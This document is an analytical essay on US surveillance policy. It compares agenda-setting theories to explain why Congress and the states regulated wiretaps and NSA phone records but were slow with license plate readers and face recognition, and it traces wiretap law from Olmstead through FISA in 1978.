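# Why some surveillance technologies draw legislative scrutiny and others do not, and what that implies for AI

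## The four surveillance technologies and what counts as legislative scrutiny

United States law treats government surveillance technologies unevenly. Congress has written long, detailed statutes on wiretapping but none specifically for the cameras that log passing cars. Political scientists study how such differences arise through agenda setting, the process by which some problems get lawmakers' attention and others do not. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many of the newest surveillance tools are AI systems, and lawmakers will probably regulate some of them and overlook others.

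Two cases show how much legislative scrutiny can differ. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents that a contractor, Edward Snowden, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. The documents showed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and within two years Congress had passed a law to end the practice. Automated license plate readers (ALPRs) arrived with much less publicity. These cameras record passing vehicles' plates with the time and place and store them for searching. The US Border Patrol adopted them in the late 1990s and police departments took them up more widely in the 2000s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024). *EFF's State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance* (Schwartz and Alajaji, 2026) dates the first American use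 to 1998.

It took until 2026, more than 25 years after that, for most states to have a statute on the cameras. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) now counts at least 28 states with such a law, according to the privacy website State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)* (2026). Six of the 28 passed their laws in 2026, so 22 had one at the end of 2025. Congress has not yet passed a law on how police use the cameras.

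### How the four technologies work

A wiretap captures the content of a conversation while it happens. Investigators once had to clip a wire to the telephone line. Today they usually take a court order to the phone company, which sends a live copy of the target's calls and messages to a monitoring room, where agents listen and record. The FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and state and local police run wiretaps in criminal cases, and intelligence agencies run others under separate law. A tap captures everything said on one line, but listening takes a lot of labor, which has helped keep the number of targets small.

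A bulk phone-record query searches metadata, which shows who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Under the NSA's program, phone companies handed over their calling records and the agency kept them in a database. Each search started from a single phone number, the "seed". One of 22 designated officials first had to find a reasonable, articulable suspicion that the number was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with the seed (one hop), every number in contact with those (two hops), and every number in contact with those in turn (three hops). If each phone had contact with 100 others and none of the lists overlapped, three hops from one seed would take in just over a million numbers, nearly all belonging to people whom nobody suspected of anything.

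In a plate reader network, cameras on light poles, bridges and patrol cars photograph every passing vehicle. Software converts the plate to text and adds the time, the coordinates and often the type and color of the car. The system then checks the plate against a "hot list" of wanted vehicles and alerts an officer to any match. The FBI supplies one such list and updates it twice a day. An officer has to confirm that a match is accurate and current before making an arrest. The system also stores the scan so that police can later look up where a car has been, and critics object mostly to this searchable record.

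Police are the main users of plate readers, but the DEA also runs a national program that links its own cameras with those of other agencies, and homeowners' associations and car repossession firms use the technology too. Volunteers had mapped over 137,000 plate readers across the country by the end of August 2026 and attributed more than 80% of them to one company, Flock Safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigns against the cameras, says in a one-page brief that Flock's customers include more than 5,000 police departments in 49 states (EFF, 2026). Cost is no longer much of a barrier. A dedicated reader may cost $15,000 to $20,000, but software that reads plates through an existing camera can cost as little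 as $50 per camera.

Face recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces to identify or verify a person. In a police search, an investigator uploads a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software locates the face, converts its features into a list of numbers, and measures how close that list is to the list for each face in a gallery. The gallery may hold booking photographs, driver's license pictures or images that a company has copied from the web. The software returns a ranked set of candidates, and a human examiner decides whether any of them appears to match. Police departments, the FBI, state motor vehicle agencies and private vendors all run such systems. A successful search yields a name, whereas a plate leads only to a car's registered owner and a phone number to a subscriber. Face recognition may also be able to identify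 drivers and passengers who appear in some plate reader images.

### What the Constitution leaves to legislatures

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures" and allows warrants only upon probable cause (text reprinted in Bomboy 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). A warrant is a judge's advance permission, and probable cause means, roughly, good reason to expect evidence of a crime. If the courts class a technique as a search, police normally need a warrant to use it. If they do not, the amendment imposes no condition, and police may use the technique on anyone unless another law forbids it.

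For a long time, courts applying the Fourth Amendment looked for physical intrusion, according to the UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). That changed with *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which federal agents had recorded a man's calls through a device on the outside of a public phone booth. The Supreme Court ruled that the amendment "protects people, not places", and judges have since asked whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The ruling protected the content of phone calls regardless of the recording's length, which was 18 minutes in *Katz*.

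Phone records, by contrast, fell under the third-party doctrine, which removes most constitutional protection from records that a person hands to a company. The Court built the doctrine in *United States v. Miller* (1976), which held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his canceled checks and deposit slips, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which held the same for the numbers a telephone subscriber dialed. It reasoned that both men had voluntarily given the information to a business and so took the risk that the business would pass it on. The Court reached a similar result for cars in *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Police had used a beeper, a small radio transmitter, to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin, and the Court found no search because anyone could see a car on a public road.

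The U.S. Supreme Court's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) set a partial limit. Each time a mobile phone connects to an antenna, the phone company logs the time and the antenna's location. Investigators obtained these records for Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect, and an FBI agent used them to make maps that placed his phone near four of the robberies. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining the records was a search and that police generally need a warrant for them, not just the easier court order that a federal statute allowed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Takes Fourth Amendment Case about Cell Phone Location Data* (2018) explains. The Court distinguished location records from dialed numbers because they are far more revealing and because a person who needs a phone to take part in modern life does not share them in any ordinary sense. But it ruled only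 on access to seven or more days of records, and it did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. Police investigating a credit union robbery had obtained a warrant for Google's location data on every phone nearby around the time of the crime. Six justices agreed that this was a search, although the data on the defendant covered only about two hours. The ruling leaves much open, including whether police can write a valid warrant of this kind at all, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

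These rulings leave the status of plate readers unclear. The cameras record cars only on roads and in other places open to view, which favors the police under *Knotts*, and in *Chatrie* Justice Elena Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because phones also go indoors with people. But a plate database lets police trace the past movements of people who were not under suspicion when the cameras recorded them, the feature that troubled the Court in *Carpenter*. Opponents of the cameras are also using state law, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California are suing the city of San Jose under the state constitution over warrantless searches. None of the rulings concerns face searches. The reasoning of the older cases would give people little protection from them, because passers-by can see a face and the state already holds the license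 photograph.

Three of the four technologies depend mainly on legislatures for their rules. In *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance* (2024), the law professors Friedman and Citron describe police data collection as largely unregulated. They reviewed the episodes since the start of the computer age in which Congress dealt with mass collection of Americans' data, and concluded that when Congress was compelled to act, it rejected unregulated collection. They also concede that legislators at every level prefer to avoid confronting the police. Their review is good evidence of what Congress does once it acts, but it cannot establish what makes Congress act, because it leaves out most of the times Congress did not.

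### A scale of outcomes

"Scrutiny" can mean anything from a newspaper story to a ban, so the outcomes need an order. From weakest to strongest:

1. Press attention. Journalists treat the technology as a problem. For plate readers this came late enough that an August 2026 headline, Reason's *The belated backlash against Flock cameras* (2026), made a point of the delay.
2. A bill. One legislator is often enough to introduce one, which makes bills plentiful. Lawmakers in at least 16 states introduced bills on plate readers in 2025, and three states enacted laws, according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states that passed license plate reader* (2025).
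3. A hearing. A committee spends its limited time on the subject and questions witnesses. Inquiries by individual members, some of whom have begun investigating plate reader companies and their data sharing, fall short of this.
4. An authorizing law, which gives an existing practice a legal basis, with or without safeguards. Part of Arkansas's 2025 law fits: it lets landowners and businesses run plate readers if they delete the data after 60 days.
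5. A restricting law, which bans a practice or makes it harder, for example by requiring a warrant or early deletion of data. Connecticut passed one in 2026. Chen (2026), in *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws*, describes its limits on police and other public agencies, in force since October 1; they include deletion after 21 days and a bar on use for immigration enforcement.

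Legislative scrutiny in the strict sense starts at the second step, since press coverage takes place outside the legislature. The steps are ranked by strength and need not happen in order, because a hearing can come before a bill and a law can pass without any hearing. A count of bills also doesn't show whether they would restrict a technology or support its use. Of the bills now before Congress, H.R. 9800 would forbid federal agencies to buy or use plate readers, while H.R. 9199 would require the border agency to upgrade the ones it has at ports of entry.

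The useful test of a plate reader law is whether police can do less after it than before, because a state can have such a law that doesn't restrict police. Kansas exempts plate data and camera locations from its open records act, as the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Use and Disclosure of Automated License Plate Recognition System Data* (2024) shows. The exemption keeps the public from obtaining this information but places no new limits on police. Where states limit storage, the limits range from three minutes in New Hampshire to five years in Alabama, according to the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's survey *Automatic License Plate Recognition Systems* (2025).

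This scale does not count action by bodies other than legislatures. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 to restrict the use of plate data, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Some local governments have ended their contracts with plate reader companies. New York and Rhode Island have agency regulations but no statute that NCSL lists, which is one reason why LAPPA, which counts regulations, has a slightly different total (23 states in September 2025). *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* are court rulings. In July 2025 Google moved location histories off its servers and onto users' own devices, and it now reports that it cannot answer the kind of warrant at issue in *Chatrie*. The lack of a statute therefore does not prove that nobody acted, and action by a court or company may lead legislators to feel that they no longer have to act.

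### Four candidate triggers

Four factors might move a technology up this scale. Each is worth testing only if it is defined so that an observer could find it in some cases and not in others.

A scandal is the public exposure of conduct widely seen as an abuse. It should have a specific date and usually involves wrongdoers or victims who can be named. Reports that officers have used plate readers to stalk people count as a scandal, but a warning that they could do so does not.

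A leak is the unauthorized disclosure of a program that was meant to stay secret, as with Snowden's disclosures. A scandal can also happen without a leak. EFF recounts how reporters and advocates uncovered misuse of plate readers through public records requests. Several states have since closed off some of those records, so exposure may depend more on leaks in future. Even a program whose cameras are in plain view can have secrets to leak. Friedman and Citron describe agreements in which police and vendors promise each other secrecy, and a practice called parallel construction, in which police hide from courts how they got a lead.

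Salience is how much attention the public and press give an issue. Researchers can measure it by counting monthly news stories or by asking people how much they have heard about a subject. A technology can be deeply unpopular with everyone who knows about it and still have almost no salience. Press attention is also the lowest level on the scale of outcomes, and hearings and votes generate news, so using salience to explain scrutiny risks circular reasoning. Only coverage that came before a legislative step can count as a cause of it.

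Scale is how many people a technology covers and how much data it collects. A wiretap on one suspect is near the low end, and license plate readers are at the high end. According to the Brennan Center's *Automatic License Plate Readers*, the Los Angeles police alone had accumulated more than 320 million plate scans by 2020, at a time when many departments had no policy on the cameras. Friedman and Citron call collection "in bulk" when it takes in everybody or any group the police choose, and "indiscriminate" when police have no reason to suspect the people concerned. Unlike the other triggers, scale has no single date, because it grows camera by camera. If scale leads to laws by itself, they should arrive as networks grow, even without a shocking event in the news.

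## What theories of agenda setting predict

Political scientists disagree about how much scandals, leaks, salience and scale affect which problems lawmakers take up. Most of their theories explain attention, so they are better at predicting bills and hearings than laws. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a think tank's review of this literature, treats adoption as a further step, in which lawmakers choose one idea over its competitors and enact it. Lawmakers can hold a dozen hearings on a technology without passing a law about it. Several of the theorists never wrote about surveillance, so applying their work to license plate readers or face recognition takes some inference.

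### Windows, bursts and sudden events

Much of this work starts from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). His framework, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it, explains policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon described three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, a crisis or an alarming statistic persuades people that government should fix something. In the policy stream, specialists such as committee staff, academics and advocacy groups draft solutions, often years before anyone in power is interested. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of leadership and shifts in the public mood. Occasionally the three come together and open a "policy window", when someone with a solution ready can attach it to the problem.

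Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often jumps to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, so solutions may have to exist in advance. They add that most policy windows close before anyone has used them. If that is right, a surveillance scandal mainly helps people who already have a bill drafted. A technology would escape legislative scrutiny if its critics had complaints but no draft bill, or if its scandal broke while legislators were busy with something else. The framework is weak for forecasting because anyone can find a window after a law has passed. The claim that solutions come first is easier to check, by looking for drafts that predate the scandal.

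Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observed that policy in most areas barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) traces this pattern to limited attention. Congress and the president can handle only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small communities of specialists who work out of public view. When a single interest dominates such a community, it holds a "policy monopoly", and a simple, positive image of the policy protects that monopoly. Civilian nuclear power had this protection while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise.

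A policy monopoly breaks down when the image of the policy changes. The monopoly over nuclear power, for example, began to collapse when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage. New participants in a debate mostly want change, and the American system gives them many places, or "venues", to seek it, so a campaign that fails in Congress may succeed in the states. Small changes in circumstances can then produce large changes in policy. The new rules tend to outlast the public's interest in the issue.

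Baumgartner and colleagues use crime policy in the late 1960s as their worked example. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it all rose together, while riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three trends was the primary cause. The 1968 act also contained the federal wiretap law, one of the main federal surveillance statutes. Congress passed it during a burst of attention to crime in general, which suggests that legislators may regulate a surveillance technology because of interest in a different issue.

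For plate readers, the monopoly would consist of police departments and vendors, and the image protecting it would be of a tool that finds stolen cars. The cameras would escape scrutiny until enough people saw them as a way of tracking ordinary drivers. This theory also leaves the most room for a technology's scale to matter. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy change to a sandpile on which grains fall steadily, causing many small landslides and a few huge ones. A burst of policy change can follow a single "mighty blow" or a series of minor events that add up. By that logic, a growing camera network could eventually lead to a law without any large scandal, though nobody could predict when.

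Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come, concentrated on a particular place or community, and known to the public and policymakers at virtually the same time. Because the news reaches everyone almost at once, officials and industry lose the chance to define the problem first. Groups that want change use the event to recruit supporters, while defenders of the status quo present it as a one-off. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that events had more effect where organized groups were ready to use them. Congress, for instance, had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil spill law, but passed one the year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989.

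Surveillance rarely does the sudden, concentrated harm that Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires, and people usually don't know that anyone has searched for them. A leak comes closest, since everyone learns of the program at once, but the harm is still spread across the population. The theory therefore predicts that technologies that spread slowly will escape scrutiny unless a specific, sympathetic victim comes forward.

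### Alarms and shocks

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, answered the common complaint that Congress neglects to supervise federal agencies by distinguishing two methods of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself looks for violations by reading documents, commissioning studies, making field observations and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). All of this takes time, and many of the violations it uncovers matter to no voter. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and ways to complain, then waits for complaints. Members spend their time on violations that somebody cares about, and they get the credit for fixing them. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that what looked like neglect was a preference for fire-alarm oversight, which they considered more efficient.

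Congress can rely on outsiders to report problems only if they can see what an agency is doing. Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, argue that this method fails for intelligence programs. Few journalists, interest groups or academics can watch these programs, and committee members who learn of a problem in a closed session cannot freely make it public. Members also have less incentive to look for problems, because closed hearings win few votes. That leaves Congress relying on leaks. Broad congressional scrutiny of the NSA's warrantless monitoring of international calls and emails, for example, followed its disclosure by *The New York Times* in 2005. Grossman and Simon draw heavily on interviews with Bob Graham and Peter Hoekstra about the limits of the intelligence committees they had chaired.

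When a surveillance technology is not secret, the people it affects can raise an alarm only if they can tell it was used on them. A driver can see a plate camera but not the officer who later searches the database, and a suspect may never learn that face recognition software suggested his name. In such cases, groups that obtain and publish records have to raise the alarm. Laws such as the Kansas exemption for plate data make that harder.

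Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked for the Church Committee, the Senate's 1975 investigation of intelligence abuses, turned the alarm idea into a cycle he calls shock theory. *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes* (Slick 2018), a review of Johnson's book *Spy Watching*, describes the steps. A scandal or intelligence failure comes to light. Congress responds by "firefighting", a short and well-publicized investigation, and may pass a law if the shock is severe. A period of intense patrolling follows. Then members turn to other priorities and their monitoring lapses, which allows the next scandal to occur.

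Johnson concludes that sustained media attention sets off the intensive investigations. On this account, leaks and scandals matter because they create that attention. He acknowledges that Snowden's leaks are an awkward case, since they produced months of front-page stories but only a modest legislative response. Whether the response was modest depends on the standard used. Congress did pass a restrictive law, but it dealt with only part of what the documents had exposed. Johnson also stresses personality. Edward Boland, the first chairman of the House intelligence committee, began as a protector of the agencies and later sponsored a ban on spending for covert programs in Central America. If chairmen differ that much, identical shocks could lead to quite different results, and the theory cannot predict who will be chairman.

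### Issues that stay quiet

Pepper Culpepper's theory, unlike the others, also predicts who wins when an issue gets little public attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he examined rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as voters paid no attention. On an obscure subject, lawmakers depend on the industry's expertise, reporters tend to adopt its way of describing the issue, and much of the rule-making happens in informal settings where business is well represented. These advantages shrink once voters start paying attention, because politicians then compete for votes on the issue.

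The National Research Council's *Engaging Privacy and Information Technology in a Digital Age* (2007) describes something similar in American privacy policy. Organized interests, especially those with a long-standing stake in existing government practice, prefer to limit the discussion to a manageable group of insiders. The report also uses the political scientist James Q. Wilson's scheme, which sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or spread out. Applied to plate readers, the scheme shows why buying them is easier than restricting them. A purchase concentrates the benefits on police and vendors and spreads the costs over every driver, which Wilson called client politics. A restriction does the reverse, and Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics because it usually takes a determined individual to push it through.

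Culpepper's theory predicts that technologies with organized users and little press coverage will escape restriction. They may still get a law if the users want legal cover and help write it. An authorizing law passed with little public notice fits the theory well, but someone simply counting statutes would wrongly take it as evidence against the theory.

### Whose privacy Congress protects

Priscilla Regan's *Legislating Privacy* (1995) applies this kind of analysis to surveillance. She traced how Congress handled computer databases of personal information, wiretapping, and polygraph tests. In each case, the threat to privacy put the issue on the agenda. The organizations that used the technology then mobilized and recast the issue as one of government efficiency, crime, or dishonest employees. Lawmakers came to see privacy as an individual interest to be "balanced" against these public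 goals. The resulting laws came late and were weaker than their first sponsors wanted. Congress restricted employers' use of polygraphs in 1988, for example, more than two decades after its first hearings on them.

The National Research Council draws on Regan to explain why Congress was slow to pass privacy laws. She found that major privacy bills had been before Congress "for years, if not decades", and that members saw no electoral benefit in championing them. She also counted seven bills from 1974 to 1984 that explicitly traded privacy for expected gains in efficiency. Progress came to depend on a few persistent legislators, such as Senator Sam Ervin, whose efforts led to the Privacy Act of 1974.

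In 1987 a Washington weekly published a list of videos rented by Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, and Congress easily passed the Video Privacy Protection Act the next year. That is much faster than the delays Regan describes would suggest, but probably no powerful user depended on rental records, which would fit the other half of her thesis.

It also fits the thesis of Murphy's *The Politics of Privacy in the Criminal Justice System* (2013), which examines more than twenty federal statutes that restrict access to personal information, including driver's licenses, school records, health histories and video rentals. Murphy calls this body of law piecemeal and reactive, and argues that it mainly protects people in the "economic mainstream". She also argues that federal statutes weaken poor people's privacy from the police. Every generally applicable privacy statute contains an exemption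 for law enforcement.

Police exemptions from these statutes rarely allow free access. Murphy finds that most of the statutes let police compel disclosure with a subpoena or court order, which are usually easier to get than a warrant. Only two require a warrant and probable cause, which the Constitution already required in both situations. But some of the lesser procedures include protections that an ordinary warrant lacks, such as advance notice to the person or a duty to destroy the data later. For cable television records, police must present "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than probable cause. Murphy's thesis therefore predicts that new laws will still let police obtain data, under conditions that vary for no obvious reason. The technologies most likely to escape legislation are those that police use mainly on people with little political influence.

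### Can legislatures keep up?

All of these theories assume that legislators need pressure to act. The law professor Orin Kerr is more optimistic about legislators. In *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies* (2004), he rejects what he calls the popular view, in which courts should lead the response to new surveillance methods and legislatures come "a distant second". He points to wiretapping, where statutes govern daily practice even though the Supreme Court has ruled that the Fourth Amendment applies.

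Kerr argues that legislatures can consult experts, write general rules before disputes arise, and amend them as technology changes, whereas courts decide one dispute at a time, after the fact. In a later blog post, *The Fourth Amendment, New Technologies, and the Case for Caution*, he quotes his own argument that judges work from a brief factual record, narrow legal briefs and a short oral argument. They may have to rely on metaphors to understand a technology like encryption, and generally can't tell whether the metaphors are accurate. Kerr concludes that courts should be cautious while a technology is changing, and observes that their restraint has often invited Congress to legislate. He also claims that legislatures "usually act at a surprisingly early stage".

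Daniel Solove disputes nearly all of this in *Fourth Amendment Codification and Professor Kerr's Misguided Call for Judicial Deference* (2005). He counts only five major changes to federal electronic surveillance law, in 1934, 1968, 1978, 1986 and 2001. The gaps between those affecting domestic surveillance were 34, 18 and 15 years. Kerr had criticized the Supreme Court for not ruling until 1979 on pen registers, devices that record the numbers a telephone dials, though police had used them widely since the 1960s. Solove replies that Congress did not regulate them until 1986. He also lists technologies that Congress had not regulated, including face recognition and satellite tracking. Many of the existing statutes have no exclusionary rule, the remedy that keeps illegally obtained evidence out of a trial, so defendants have little reason to challenge violations.

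Solove explains the delays by arguing that Congress usually passes a law only after "a dramatic event" or a major uproar. Courts have to rule whenever a case raises an issue, whereas Congress can ignore it indefinitely. A dramatic event can also lead Congress to expand surveillance powers, as when it hurried through the USA PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Solove doubts that either courts or Congress has a strong advantage in making rules.

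The rulings that Solove discusses offer a rough test of Kerr's claim that judicial restraint invites legislation. Congress passed a financial privacy law two years after *Miller* left bank records unprotected. It protected newsrooms two years after the Court allowed a police search of a student newspaper in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), and it regulated pen registers seven years after *Smith*. But it did nothing after *Dow Chemical* (1986) allowed high-powered aerial photography, and it had not regulated tracking devices when Solove wrote, 22 years after *Knotts*. Three responses out of five is better than Solove's tone suggests, though the sample is tiny and not random. The three laws protected bank customers, newspapers and telephone subscribers, as Murphy would expect.

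License plate readers fit Solove's account better. The Supreme Court has not ruled on them, so Congress was free to act and, under Kerr's theory, invited to, but it still has not done so.

### The predictions compared

Nearly all of the theories can explain why plate readers went unregulated for so long, so that fact alone doesn't show which theory is right. Cases where their predictions differ are more useful for comparing them. If a police tool used mainly in poor neighborhoods attracts months of bad publicity, the work of Johnson and Culpepper suggests a strong response, while Murphy's suggests a weak one or none. If a network keeps growing with no single shocking event, Birkland's theory gives no reason to expect a law, but the sandpile version of punctuated equilibrium does.

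| Theory | Expected trigger | Technologies it expects to escape | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdon: policy windows | Public attention, a ready proposal and political motive coincide | Those whose critics have no bill drafted, or whose scandal comes at a busy time | Major laws that regularly pass with no proposal prepared beforehand |
| Baumgartner and colleagues: punctuated equilibrium | A changed image brings in new participants and venues, after one large event or many small ones | Those that specialists control and the public sees as useful crime-fighting tools | Steady tightening year by year, with no change of image |
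| Birkland: focusing events | A sudden harm that the public and lawmakers discover together | Those that spread gradually and do diffuse or invisible harm | Restricting laws that arrive as often without such events as after them |
| McCubbins and Schwartz: fire alarms | Complaints from voters or organized groups | Secret programs, and tools whose targets never learn of their use | Lawmakers who find most problems through routine inspection |
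| Johnson: shock theory | A scandal or failure with sustained media coverage | Intelligence programs that never make the front page | Long, heavy coverage with little response, or close monitoring that never lapses |
| Culpepper: quiet politics | High salience, which weakens organized interests | Low-salience tools with organized police and vendor support | Strict laws that pass over organized opposition while few voters have heard of the issue |
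| Regan: slow, diluted privacy law | Years of work by a few committed legislators | Tools with powerful users, at least for the first decade or more | Quick, strict laws against the united opposition of the technology's users |
| Murphy: mainstream protection | A threat to the privacy of middle-class people | Police tools used mainly on the poor | General privacy laws with no police exemption, or strict limits on tools used mainly on the poor |
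| Kerr: legislatures lead | New technology, especially where courts hold back | Few, and not for long | Decades without a statute where courts have left the field open |
| Solove: legislatures lag | A dramatic event or major uproar | Any technology that causes no uproar | Regular updates to surveillance law in calm periods |

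## Wiretapping: court rulings, scandals and expiring laws

Wiretapping is the longest-running test of these theories. Congress has made six major changes to electronic surveillance law since 1934, counting Solove's five and a 2008 law. Some followed scandals or leaks, some followed court rulings, and others passed because an earlier law had expired or was about to. Court rulings and expiring laws are not among the four candidate triggers, but they mattered at least as much in this case.

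### From *Olmstead* to the crime bill of 1968

During Prohibition, federal agents tapped the telephone lines of Roy Olmstead, a Seattle bootlegger, for months from outside his house and office, although state law made wiretapping a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928). According to Justia's *Electronic Surveillance and the Fourth Amendment*, Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned mainly that agents who never trespassed had not searched anything, and that a conversation was not a tangible item they could seize. The breach of state law made no difference, because federal courts excluded only evidence that officers had obtained in violation of the Constitution. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissenting, called the wiretapping "dirty business".

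Taft left the matter to legislators. In a passage that the National Constitution Center reprints, he wrote that "Congress may, of course, protect the secrecy of telephone messages" by making intercepted calls inadmissible in federal trials.

Congress took six years to act on this invitation, longer than Kerr's theory would suggest, and even then wiretapping was not its main concern. The Communications Act of 1934 set up the Federal Communications Commission to regulate telephones and radio. Section 605 forbade anyone to intercept a communication and divulge its contents without the sender's permission. Congress took most of that wording from a 1927 radio law and said little about police wiretaps when it passed the act. The section gained force in *Nardone v. United States* (1937), when the Supreme Court ruled that the ban covered federal agents and kept their wiretap evidence out of court.

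Over the next three decades, Congress considered many wiretapping bills but enacted none. The Justice Department interpreted section 605 as prohibiting only interception combined with disclosure, so agents could listen as long as nobody outside the government learned what they heard. In 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt told his attorney general to approve taps on suspected spies and subversives. Some members of Congress wanted to let prosecutors use wiretap evidence, while others wanted a real ban. The House narrowly defeated a wiretap bill in 1941 and passed one in 1954 that died in the Senate. Probably neither side was unhappy enough to compromise, since agents could keep listening and opponents could keep the results out of federal trials. In the mid-1960s Senator Edward Long held hearings that exposed illegal taps and bugs by federal tax agents, but those hearings alone did not lead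 to a statute.

The Supreme Court ended the stalemate in 1967. In June, *Berger v. New York* struck down a state law that let judges authorize eavesdropping. The justices objected that the law did not require police to specify the crime or the conversations they were after, allowed two months of listening on a single showing of cause, and did not require notice to the target. After *Katz* followed in December, police could no longer rely on state eavesdropping laws like New York's, and a tap without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment.

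The police and their supporters in Congress therefore needed a new statute, and the *Berger* opinion effectively listed what it should contain. Senator John McClellan had introduced a wiretap bill in January 1967. Senator Roman Hruska introduced another on June 29, seventeen days after *Berger*, and the Judiciary Committee merged the two into Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act. This is close to what Kingdon's framework describes, since a draft already existed when public alarm about crime opened the policy window. The House gave the bill final approval on June 6, 1968, the day Robert Kennedy died of gunshot wounds.

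Title III sets strict rules for wiretaps. Investigators need a judge's order for each tap, with probable cause to believe that the target is involved in a crime on the law's list, and must explain why ordinary methods have failed or probably would. An order lasts up to 30 days unless a judge renews it, agents must try not to record irrelevant calls, and the target normally learns of the tap afterward. Congress also required yearly counts of the orders, which the federal courts' administrative office still compiles, according to U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Reports*. These counts are a small piece of what McCubbins and Schwartz call police-patrol oversight, built into the law.

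Yet Title III authorized wiretapping as much as it restricted it. It let prosecutors use wiretap evidence in court, which section 605 had barred for 30 years. President Lyndon Johnson, who had asked Congress to ban nearly all wiretapping outside national security cases, signed the crime bill but called this part of it "an unwise and potentially dangerous step".

### The exposures of the 1970s

Title III did not cover national security surveillance. The Supreme Court had left that question open in a footnote to *Katz*, and Congress stated in the 1968 law that it was not limiting whatever power the president had in this area. The Court narrowed the gap in 1972, in a case usually known as *Keith*, by requiring warrants for surveillance of domestic threats. It did not rule on foreign intelligence, and it suggested that Congress might set special standards, which Congress did not do until 1978.

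A long run of revelations came in between. *Time for a New Tech-Centric Church-Pike* (Doss, 2019) lists the Watergate break-in and hearings, allegations of CIA plots to assassinate foreign leaders, military officers infiltrating activist groups, and files on Americans including Benjamin Spock and Martin Luther King. In December 1974 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on the antiwar movement at home. The next month the Senate, with new members elected after Watergate, voted to create a select committee under Frank Church. The House set up its own inquiry in February, but the inquiry lost its first chairman, fought with the Ford administration over CIA documents and never officially issued a final report.

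Doss, a former NSA lawyer, attributes much of the earlier neglect to how Congress divided its work. The armed services committees could oversee the military but not the CIA or the FBI, and the judiciary committees could oversee the FBI but not the NSA. No committee could oversee all of these agencies until the select committees were created. The Church Committee documented that the NSA and its predecessors had received copies of international telegrams from the cable companies for about 30 years. Congress had not scrutinized this program, called SHAMROCK, despite the huge number of messages it covered, because almost nobody in Congress knew about it.

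The main law that resulted was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. For the first time, the government needed a court's approval before wiretapping inside the United States for intelligence purposes. It had to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or an agent of one. Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) to hear these applications in secret, with only the government present.

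This is the best example of a scandal leading to a restrictive law, and it fits the first half of Johnson's shock theory well. But the scandal was not the only cause. Doss quotes a House report on the bill, which pointed out that the Supreme Court had never decided whether presidents could order warrantless foreign intelligence surveillance. Officials who continued this surveillance therefore ran a legal risk, and both the Ford and Carter administrations backed legislation. The law came almost four years after the first big newspaper story and six years after *Keith*.

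Scholars also disagree about how much the reforms achieved. Doss credits the hearings with new statutes, new executive orders and a framework of oversight that has lasted, despite serious shortcomings. Bigo, Mc Cluskey and Tréguer (2024) argue in *Intelligence Oversight in Times of Transnational Impunity* that intelligence scandals tend to bring only marginal changes, and that oversight can help to legitimize the secret work it is supposed to control. Both views are partly right here. After 1978, intelligence agencies had to go to a judge in cases where they previously had not, but they also gained a secure legal basis for surveillance whose legality had been uncertain.

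### 1986: a law without an outcry

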